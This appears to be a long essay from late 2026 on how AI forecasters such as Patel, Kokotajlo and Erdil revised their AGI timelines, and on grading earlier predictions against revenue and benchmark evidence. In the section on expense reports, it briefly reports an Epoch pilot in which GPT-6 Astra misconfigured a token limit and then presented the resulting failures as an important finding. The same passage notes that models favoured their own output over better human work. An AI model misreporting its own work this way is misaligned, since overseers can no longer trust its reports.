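Patel argued that if people pay $100 billion for an AI system, it must be useful to them, and that AlphaZero would never have earned that much. Erdil replied that people pay trillions for oil. He was right that high revenue doesn't prove a technology is general or about to transform the economy. Revenue can also understate progress, because the price of a given level of ability has fallen so quickly. But training on test questions can raise a benchmark score more easily than revenue, and outsiders can check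 revenue.

Anthropic's revenue totals come from its stock-market prospectus, which Nolan (2026) covers in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Sacra's *Anthropic* quotes third-quarter revenue from the same document and adds its own estimate of the annualised rate (a year's revenue at the current pace). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives earlier annualised rates. OpenAI's quarterly total comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its annualised rate from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

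| Company | Measure | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue earned | First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Nolan |
| Anthropic | Revenue earned | First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Nolan |
| Anthropic | Revenue earned | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | Sacra |
| Anthropic | Annualised rate | July 2025 | $4 billion | The Next Web |
| Anthropic | Annualised rate | January 2026 | Over $9 billion | The Next Web |
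| Anthropic | Annualised rate (estimate) | End of October 2026 | $80 billion | Sacra |
| OpenAI | Revenue earned | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | The Information |
| OpenAI | Annualised rate | End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | EconoTimes |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had put the company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Annualised figures exceed yearly totals when a company is growing. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, gives only $40 billion.

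OpenAI is about halfway to $100 billion and a tenth of the way to $500 billion. The two companies together were earning at a rate of about $130 billion a year in the autumn, but Besiroglu's forecast was for OpenAI alone. He also gave no deadline, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

If the test is meant to measure what AI can do, it shouldn't matter which company earns the money, and Anthropic is closer to passing it. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. Sacra's estimate of its annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At the slower pace of those three months, Anthropic would reach $500 billion in early 2029.

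A company can increase its revenue without making a profit if its low prices attract customers who wouldn't pay the full cost. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that OpenAI is still far from profitable. But Nolan reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 19% in the second quarter, excluding the cost of paying staff in shares. This makes it hard to attribute Anthropic's growth to selling below cost.

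Patel's essay predicted that AI models would start earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Less than a year later, the combined revenue of two companies had passed $100 billion. He also wrote that models were becoming more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Judged by revenue, they have become useful faster than he expected.

### What held AI back in 2026

Firms can adopt AI quickly when they want to. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than 14 times that of a year earlier. Being able to buy through existing suppliers probably helped. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many large companies already have accounts, which may let them skip some of the approvals that Amodei described. But the spending is concentrated, with five customers providing about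 a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The Information attributes the recovery in OpenAI's growth partly to demand for its more recent models. That supports the missing-capability explanation, because customers who were still struggling to adopt the old models would have had little reason to spend more on new ones. But OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed flat from the end of September to the end of November, even though it had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Customers may have needed time to adopt it, or they may have preferred Anthropic. Two months of revenue from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

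Patel pointed out in October 2025 that coding accounted for most of what businesses spent on access to the models, while accountants and consultants seemed to have gained little. Karpathy thought coding had an advantage because programmers already work in text and have tools that show exactly what has changed in a file. Nobody has built an equivalent for slides, so an agent's changes are hard to review. Firms could make existing models more useful for this work by building such a tool.

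Patel doubted that this was the whole explanation, because models were also disappointing at work that involves only text. The researcher Andy Matuschak had tried to get them to write good flashcards. He gave them examples, fine-tuned them and let them look things up, but the results didn't satisfy him. Matuschak was eager to use AI and didn't need anyone's approval, so slow adoption can't explain his failure.

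Anthropic provides a similar test, because its staff have the company's best models and strong reasons to use them. Yet in early 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the company's overall progress by only 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. The fourfold gain that staff reported in March was in their own output, not the company's progress. There was also no adoption barrier for the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees in November.

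Evidence from the job market is weaker. In May 2026, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei was now "changing the narrative", but a change in one executive's message doesn't show how many people lost their jobs. Economic growth is also weak evidence so far, and Karpathy's prediction of 2% hasn't really been tested. Patel puts the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year, and $130 billion is roughly a quarter of 1% of that. Even if customers gained several times what they paid, the effect would be easy to miss in GDP.

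Most of this evidence suggests that the main obstacle is AI's missing capabilities, with slow adoption adding a delay of months. Even a full year's delay would explain only part of the shortfall. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a one-year delay would mean that Anthropic's current models could eventually earn $800 billion a year, or 1.6% of the world's wages. AI is cheaper than people, but even at a tenth of their cost, that money would pay for only about 16% of the world's paid work. The rest would have to wait for better models or robots.

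## Who changed their minds, and why

In December 2025 Patel treated the labs' low revenue as evidence that AGI was not close. Less than a year later he expected superintelligence by 2030. Kokotajlo moved his dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. These are the main revisions for which the forecaster gave a reason:

| Who and when | Revision | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
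| Kokotajlo, February 2025 | AGI: from 2027 to 2028 | Lifland and Jurkovic's estimate of what AI would still lack after mastering the benchmarks | Colleagues' argument |
| Erdil, March 2025 | AI that can do any remote job: from 40 years away to 30 | Progress in maths and the labs' revenue | New results |
| Patel, June 2025 | AGI: later, by an unstated amount | Building AI tools for his podcast | Personal use |
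| Kokotajlo, August 2025 | AGI: from 2028 to the end of 2029 | A talk with Ryan Greenblatt | Conversation |
| Kokotajlo, November 2025 | AGI: from the end of 2029 to 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | New results |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AGI: from the end of 2030 to about mid-2029 | New time horizons and Claude Opus 4.6 | New results |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence: from most of a decade away to 2030 or sooner | Debates, and AI's progress on checkable problems | Conversation and new results |
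| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: from the end of 2028 to 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic | New results |

### Patel's even bets

Patel said he had changed sides on the intelligence explosion "three, four times" while preparing for an April 2025 interview. According to an undated episode note from the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040.

In June he named two dates he would bet on at even odds. The first was 2028, for an AI that could do his small business's taxes. He based that date on the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

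Patel's second forecast was 2032, for an AI that learns on the job as well as a person does, in any white-collar job. After six months, for instance, an AI video editor would understand his tastes and his audience as well as a human editor would. Patel could not see how to add this ability to current models. But seven years seemed a long time to him, because GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

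Patel wrote that spending a hundred hours building tools had lengthened his timelines, but he did not say what date he had started from. A 50% chance of AGI by 2032 and a 60% chance by 2040 could also belong to a single forecast, because he expected the yearly chance to drop sharply after 2030. The essay may therefore have been mainly a more precise public statement of a view he already held, though building the tools had pushed his timelines somewhat later.

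Replies to the essay show that dates and reasons were only loosely connected. Like Patel, Greenblatt expected things to "go crazy" around 2032, but he rejected Patel's explanation of what was holding AI back. Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of the essay but gave even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate.

Patel's dates hardly moved in his December essay, which Grilo reposted. He put human-level learning on the job 5 to 10 years away and AGI "in the next decade or two". But he gave new reasons, citing what the labs were buying and how little they earned, whereas in June he had written about his own office.

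He also defended raising the bar for AGI. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he wrote, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that jobs required more than he had realised. He expected to reach the same conclusion again in 2030, when some knowledge work would still not be automated. Learning from a failed prediction is sensible, but someone who expects to keep finding new gaps will give little weight to it when any one of them closes.

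### Patel changes sides

Patel replaced that forecast for 2030 after eleven months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that AIs would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Patel also predicted that by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year", they would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

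Patel (2026) kept his complaint about learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor", and that current AIs were worse than people at almost everything. He changed his mind only about whether automated researchers could overcome that weakness. He now expects them to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and expects general competence to follow. Kokotajlo had described the same order of events to Rodriguez in 2025.

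Patel says AI's results in maths did much to persuade him. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks this narrow ability is worth more in AI research than in maths. Mathematicians often value a proof mainly for the ideas it leads to, whereas a lab will adopt any training method that works.

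He took an example from Sholto Douglas, who argues that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Several of them had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, so a tireless AI that combined known ideas might have invented it before they did. The example benefits from hindsight, because it starts from the one combination that worked.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI progress depends on good data and good measures of success, and that people have to work hard to create both. Patel had paid for a study by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did, which seems to support Wu's objection. But most of the gains in data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers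 can produce without expertise in any other field. The study covers only pre-training, not the practice tasks that labs buy from doctors and other experts, which Patel had cited in December as a sign that AGI was not near.

Patel also credits debates "both on and off the podcast" over the three months before the essay. On 11 September he released *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), with John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. Six days later, in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he and Brown discussed what the surge in maths implied for automated research. OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September, so Patel encountered the conversations and the results at almost the same time, and it is hard to say which influenced him more.

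Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project worked with Patel on significant parts of the essay. In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Larsen's median for superintelligence was 2030, the year Patel later adopted. Patel may have reached that date by his own reasoning, but it is not independent support for the project's forecasts.

### Kokotajlo moves later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's largest revisions came before any of these interviews. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, lists his median for AGI as roughly 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by that November, and 2027 in late 2022, when he joined OpenAI. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, so it was already a year later than the date in the scenario's title when he presented *AI 2027* to Patel in April.

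In early 2026, several newspapers mistakenly compared 2027, which had been the most likely single year, with his new median of about 2030. This made his forecast seem to have moved back by three years. The difference between the old and new medians was about two and a half years.

The project's list also includes Eli Lifland, whose AGI forecast moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024. He attributes the last part of that move at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". His unusually candid explanation shows how people can adopt their friends' forecasts without any new evidence.

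In 2025, Kokotajlo and Patel both moved their AGI forecasts to later dates, as did much of the field. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models made short timelines popular early that year, but that in the second half forecasts became later than they had been before those models appeared. Both men may simply have been responding to the same evidence or mood as everyone else.

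By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo expected. He and his colleagues also gave a little weight to the predictions of some researchers they respect at AI companies, who expected automated research even sooner. In August he became more confident because three ways of extrapolating to automated coding had given him nearly the same date. He called them independent, although he had guessed the inputs to all of them himself.

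The biggest shock came in November, when METR estimated, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this means AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that outcome less than a 4% chance. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

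An outcome this unlikely under a model is a good reason to revise the model. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much less of a shock.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their minds too fast. After writing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, he grew uneasy about the conclusions others were drawing from them. METR measured how much AI speeds up AI research, but did not study whether automated researchers would go on to produce AI that beats experts at everything, the step most sceptics dispute. Someone who expects a lack of data from other fields to block that step has no reason to change their mind because of the report.

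Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes almost the opposite complaint, that many people should have changed their minds months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed. He also worries that some now expect superintelligence in 2027, a year in which he puts the chance of even a superhuman AI researcher at somewhat under 50%. The two criticisms are compatible, since a forecaster who changes their mind too late can still overshoot.

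### The other guests

Erdil and Besiroglu now work at Google DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported in August that Google was seeking their company's technology and staff. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the deal by 12 September and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed he had joined DeepMind in August.

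In late November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. In April 2025, he had told Patel 2045 for AI that could do any remote job, and Besiroglu had said 2040. If "full automation" includes physical work, Erdil's forecast has moved earlier by more than five years.

Erdil also expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. The video game prediction is very close to Besiroglu's 2025 test of whether he and Erdil had been wrong, yet Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040. Either the test was less informative than Besiroglu thought, or Erdil will have to move his median further.

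Paul Christiano now sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He already took early dates seriously in 2023, when his forecast implied at least a 15% chance of AI doing human jobs by about 2027. The two forecasts cover different events, but his probability of drastic change by 2027 seems to have roughly doubled.

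The remaining guests changed their views of particular methods more clearly than their AGI timelines, although Chollet did shorten his timeline after o3. Karpathy came to think better of coding agents, but that doesn't by itself mean he has dropped his estimate that AGI is a decade away. Douglas changed his explanation of why agents fail. Sutton, now at Oak Lab, speaks more warmly of language models but still considers continual learning the missing piece.

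### Whether the interviews brought them closer

On the programme, guests mainly described changes of mind that had happened elsewhere. None of their reasons in the table is something they heard in an interview. Kokotajlo's talk with Greenblatt was apparently private, and most of the other reasons were published results.

The podcast may have slowly changed its host's mind. Kokotajlo made his argument about automated research to Patel on air in April 2025 and repeated it beneath the June essay. Patel rejected it in December and accepted it only after AI had begun to solve famous maths problems. By then he knew the argument well enough to see what those results might imply for it.

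Kokotajlo and Erdil have been giving dates for long enough to compare them. The last column divides Erdil's expected wait by Kokotajlo's:

| When | Kokotajlo | Erdil | Gap | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2027 | About 2063 | 36 years | About 11 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | About 2045 | 17 years | About 6 |
| November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | 2040 | 12 to 13 years | About 12 |

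The milestones vary a little from row to row, so the figures are rough. Erdil, who compares timelines by ratio, told Barnett that in 2023 his timeline, Ajeya Cotra's and Kokotajlo's were each about a factor of three apart, which put him and Kokotajlo about a factor of nine apart. The gap between those two in years has since shrunk by almost two-thirds, mostly because Erdil changed his forecast before he first appeared on Patel's programme, but the ratio is about the same as in 2023.

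Patel had expected Kokotajlo and Erdil's November 2026 conversation to be a debate, but found that they agreed on far more than he had thought. They sound closer when they give probabilities. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10 to 20%. Both think even the lower figure is high enough that governments need a serious plan.

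They also agree on what they disagree about. In 2025 Erdil based his argument on missing capabilities, the hidden complexity of jobs and the shortage of chips. He now says he differs from Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly on how likely a software-only intelligence explosion is. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as slow learning to "melt away" once research accelerates. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that, and Patel has come to agree with Kokotajlo on this question.

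## How the predictions have turned out

By 5 December 2026, the dates for most of the short-term predictions in these interviews had passed, while the dates for AGI itself were still in the future. Some of the predictions were only a couple of words long. For example, when Patel assumed that AI would have "totally solved" flight booking by May 2026, Douglas replied, "Yeah, totally," and whether he was right depends on what "solved" means.

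### Scoring rules

Before looking at the result, a fair scorer decides what the guest claimed, what the deadline is and what test would settle it. The scorer then marks the prediction as met, missed, not yet due or too vague to grade. Legg's "by 2028" means by the end of 2028, because he expected somebody to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong.

Guests rarely said how often an AI had to succeed, so the standard for each prediction depends on its wording. A prediction that AI would be able to do something requires only occasional success, while one that used "reliably" or "solved" requires success nearly every time. A grade includes "probably" when it rests on indirect evidence.

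Predictions with probabilities need a different kind of score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − o)².

On the Brier score, 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If someone gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, the score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.16. Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the chance is 40% can expect an average score of 0.24 by saying so, 0.28 by saying 60%, and 0.40 by saying 0%.

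The Brier score is most useful when averaged over many predictions, and these guests gave very few probabilities. Legg's 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then. If Christiano's prediction for 2040 comes true, his 40% would score 0.36 and his rebuilt estimate of nearly 60% would score about 0.16.

### Tests of real work

Many of the predictions concern jobs, so tests made from paid work are better evidence than exam questions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one such test, the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

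*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, October 2025) reported that the best agent, Manus, had produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and the worst, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 0.8%. Eight months after the launch, the top score was 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That is more than six times as high, but clients would still have rejected about five projects in six. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, so most are substantial.

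Epoch AI tested whether models could replace its staff. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

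An average of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the points a model wins may be the easy ones. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. For instance, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but put so much into a chart that it no longer communicated well. But the average leaves out basic chart-making, which Epoch dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that task. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the score will rise more slowly than AI's usefulness.

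In the round that Hong published on 17 November, none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If Epoch scored whole tasks as passes or failures, as the Remote Labor Index does, Fable's 82% would become zero. A reader who sees only one of these scores could therefore misjudge how close AI is to doing the work.

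### The grades

By these rules, the predictions stood as follows on 5 December 2026:

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI that seems like a generally well-educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Met | By June, models did well in long sessions on very hard problems |
| Legg, October 2023 | 50% chance of AGI | End of 2028 | Not yet due | The best models still fall short of Epoch's staff |
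| Christiano, October 2023 | AI capable of building a Dyson sphere: 15%, then 40% | 2030, then 2040 | Not yet due | For 2030, he thought AI must do human jobs by about 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AGI that can serve as an AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Models are strong at engineering, weaker at choosing what to study |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Basic mouse-click errors mostly gone | End of 2025 | Too vague | He did not say which errors count, or how few must remain |
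| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | An agent that can organise an office party, unreliably | End of 2025 | Probably met | An Anthropic demonstration had already planned a camping trip |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Agents still unable to work alone for long | End of 2025 | Met | The best agent did 2.5% of freelance projects acceptably |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can book a flight | End of 2025 | Probably met | The same demonstration got through a booking site |
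| Besiroglu, April 2025 | AI can finish any new computer game | None given | Too vague | Models have mastered a hard game, but not a new one chosen at random |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Software agents do close to a junior engineer's day | May 2026 | Met | Agents had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours by February |
| Douglas, May 2025 | AI can apply three effects in Photoshop | May 2026 | Probably met | Models complete many harder computer tasks |
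| Douglas, May 2025 | Flight booking "totally solved" | May 2026 | Probably missed | Leading models still failed many computer tasks months later |
| Douglas, May 2025 | AI reliably fills out expense reports | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Models can fill in forms but often miss their own mistakes |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do his business's taxes | End of 2028 | Not yet due | The task needs judgement as well as form-filling |
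| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that a company could employ like interns | About 2035 | Not yet due | No model has met Epoch's employee standard |

Kokotajlo's prediction about mouse clicks and Besiroglu's about a game sounded concrete, but Kokotajlo gave no success rate and Besiroglu gave no date. Besiroglu's test may soon be gradable anyway. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That result doesn't meet Besiroglu's test, because he wanted a game newer than the model's training data, and *Slay the Spire* has been out for years and has guides that are easy to find.

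### A junior engineer's day

Douglas predicted that by some point between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer", or else manage about two hours on their own to a good standard. METR's figures support both versions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and the best 80% horizon reached three hours in April. METR bases these horizons on how long tasks take skilled professionals, and a junior engineer would take longer.

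METR's tasks are tidier than an engineer's everyday work, which counts against his prediction. Naam's correction for real work, a factor of 33 to 41, would cut the three-hour figure to about five minutes. OpenAI's own agents still needed human help with most of their longer tasks that summer.

The prediction still counts as met because Douglas said what agents could do, not how reliably they could do it. Minutes later, he said that they did well only with a focused problem and good feedback, and Bricken added that results would vary a lot between tasks. If Douglas had said that a company could hand an agent a junior engineer's whole job, the prediction would count as missed.

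In September, writers at Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, went further, calling GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers. They had used more than 20 billion tokens of it on practical work. This came four months after Douglas's deadline, so it doesn't improve his grade, but it suggests that he was right about the direction of progress.

### Flights and receipts

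The flight-booking prediction is the hardest of the May 2026 predictions to meet because it uses the word "solved". In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.

Booking a flight is probably easier than an average task on that test. If it involves a fifth as much work, errors are equally likely throughout, and the score is a plain success rate, Sol would book correctly about 92% of the time (0.657^(1/5)). About one booking in twelve would go wrong, too often for most travellers to consider the task solved. This estimate is rough, and an agent trained specifically on airline websites could do much better.

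Erdil's prediction about flights required less to come true. Bricken told Patel that in an early Anthropic demonstration, an agent had planned a camping trip for him, checking weather patterns and navigating what he remembered as a US government booking site. He also called the internet "kind of a hostile place" for agents, with its cookie notices and other interruptions. An agent that could plan that trip by May 2025 could very likely book at least some flights by December.

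This was the second year in a row that Douglas had overestimated how well agents would use computers. In the same interview, he admitted that they were worse at it than he had predicted in 2024, and attributed this to a temporary lapse.

The deadline for his prediction about expense reports is 31 December. OpenAI says Astra can take over chores such as filling out online forms and updating customer records, so it should be able to complete an expense form. Doing so reliably is harder, because an agent that handles 99% of receipts correctly would get every item right in only 82% of reports with 20 receipts.

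It could do better by asking about the doubtful ones, and Douglas expected it to do that too by the end of 2026. Epoch's tests give some reason to doubt that models know when to ask. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In November, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that habit might confidently file a wrong expense claim.

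Patel's tax bet depends on the same skill, because the AI may have to ask him whether a hotel stay was for business. He offered even odds in June 2025. He now thinks AI could match the best experts in every field as early as 2027, so he would presumably want different odds.

### From an hour's conversation to AGI

Amodei's prediction came true as he worded it. In August 2023 he said two or three years, which gave him until August 2026. In June 2026, *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Karpathy considered Fable 5 a step change, especially in long sessions on very difficult problems. Amodei's standard, an hour of educated conversation, is lower. A determined examiner could probably still have found a task the model couldn't do, perhaps one of the unfamiliar games that most models were failing at the time, but Amodei was predicting how the model would seem to someone talking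 to it.

Patel later remembered the prediction as AGI within two or three years, and that version would be less accurate. In November, Mollick (2026) asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* whether Anthropic's newest models qualified as AGI. He defined AGI as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. He answered "almost", because AI still does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

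Legg set his bar for AGI at what people can typically do, not what experts can do. Models still fall short of it because they are bad at learning from months of experience, as people typically do. Mollick's verdict might suggest that Legg's prediction has nearly come true, but this gap could last for a long time.

Aschenbrenner's deadline for an AI that can replace a researcher is the end of 2027. In Epoch's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These are failures of research taste, and progress in engineering may not fix them.

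Karpathy's ten-year estimate has more than eight years left. So far, at least by Epoch's standard, he has been right that companies could not simply employ an agent as they would an intern. But nothing that happened in 2026 rules out agents meeting his own standard in 2028, which would make his estimate about seven years too late.

### Todd's review

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked a wider set of forecasts in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the 18 months after the spring 2025 interviews. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, were among the furthest behind, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Here are some of his comparisons:

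| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
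| Solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd himself had given the last event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86. A forecast of 1%, one-seventh of his, would have scored only slightly worse, at 0.98.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he hedged between the faster trend and the older one. He had also expected scores to rise by a fixed number of percentage points each year, when they were closer to doubling. If a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year, adding five points a year brings it to 20% two years later, while doubling brings it to 40%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but on many tests in 2025 they were still low.

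Leaders of AI companies were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and thinks a listener who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Douglas isn't a chief executive, but his predictions about computer use were also too optimistic.

In April 2025, Patel argued to Alexander and Kokotajlo that every stage of AI had been harder than the strongest optimists expected. Alexander answered that surveys of researchers had almost always been too pessimistic, and recalled one from 2022 that put some things AI could already do about ten years away. Kokotajlo mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's bet that AI would earn less than $1 billion by 2025. Patel and Alexander could both be right, since Patel was talking about the strongest optimists and Alexander about the average forecaster. Todd's results clearly support Alexander's claim about the average.

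Alexander had also told Patel that the usual fate of a scenario like *AI 2027* was "being totally humiliated". Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts so far, with events moving at 70 to 90% of its pace. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70 to 90% of that pace, it would arrive after about 26 to 33 months, between roughly June and December 2027. But the scenario's boldest claims are about what happens after that, and its accuracy so far is weak evidence about whether they will prove right.

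Todd's review also mostly covers benchmarks and revenue. He and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated AI" is therefore fair for benchmark scores and revenue, but not for AI's effect on the wider economy.

### Early dates fall due first

Any scoring done in 2026 favours people who are good at predicting a year ahead, and they may not be right about AGI. Kokotajlo and Erdil had similar expectations for 2025, with agents that could do some errands and little more, so the accuracy of those predictions can't show which of them is right about the next twenty years.

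Late forecasts also have the advantage that they can go years longer without being proved wrong. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2028, *AI 2027* will have been too early. Nobody can show that Erdil's original forecast of 2045 was too early until that year has passed. Fast progress before then can make 2045 look less likely, but only the arrival of AGI would prove it too late.

A fairer comparison uses the probabilities the two men gave in November 2026 for an intelligence explosion within about three years. Taking these as 50% for Kokotajlo and 15% for Erdil, Kokotajlo's Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.25 either way, while Erdil's would be 0.72 if the explosion happened and 0.02 if it didn't. But three years without an explosion would be weak evidence that Erdil had understood AI better, because that outcome is only 1.7 times as likely on his figures as on Kokotajlo's. An explosion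 would be 3.3 times as likely on Kokotajlo's figures as on Erdil's.

More predictions for the years in between would help. In February 2026 the Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks, including rebuilding the web interface of the *GATE* model, which has more than forty parameters. He counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. AI failed all of them, though Hong and colleagues say he expects that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* gives his probability and date for each task, so anyone can score his predictions later.

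In a broader forecast, MIT researchers expect most models to complete 80 to 95% of text-based work tasks at a minimally sufficient level by 2029, according to Fortune's *MIT finds AI mostly produces minimally sufficient work* (2026). They add that widespread automation may still be some distance away in fields that can't tolerate many errors. Ho's standard is higher, so AI could meet the MIT forecast on time and still produce work he wouldn't use.
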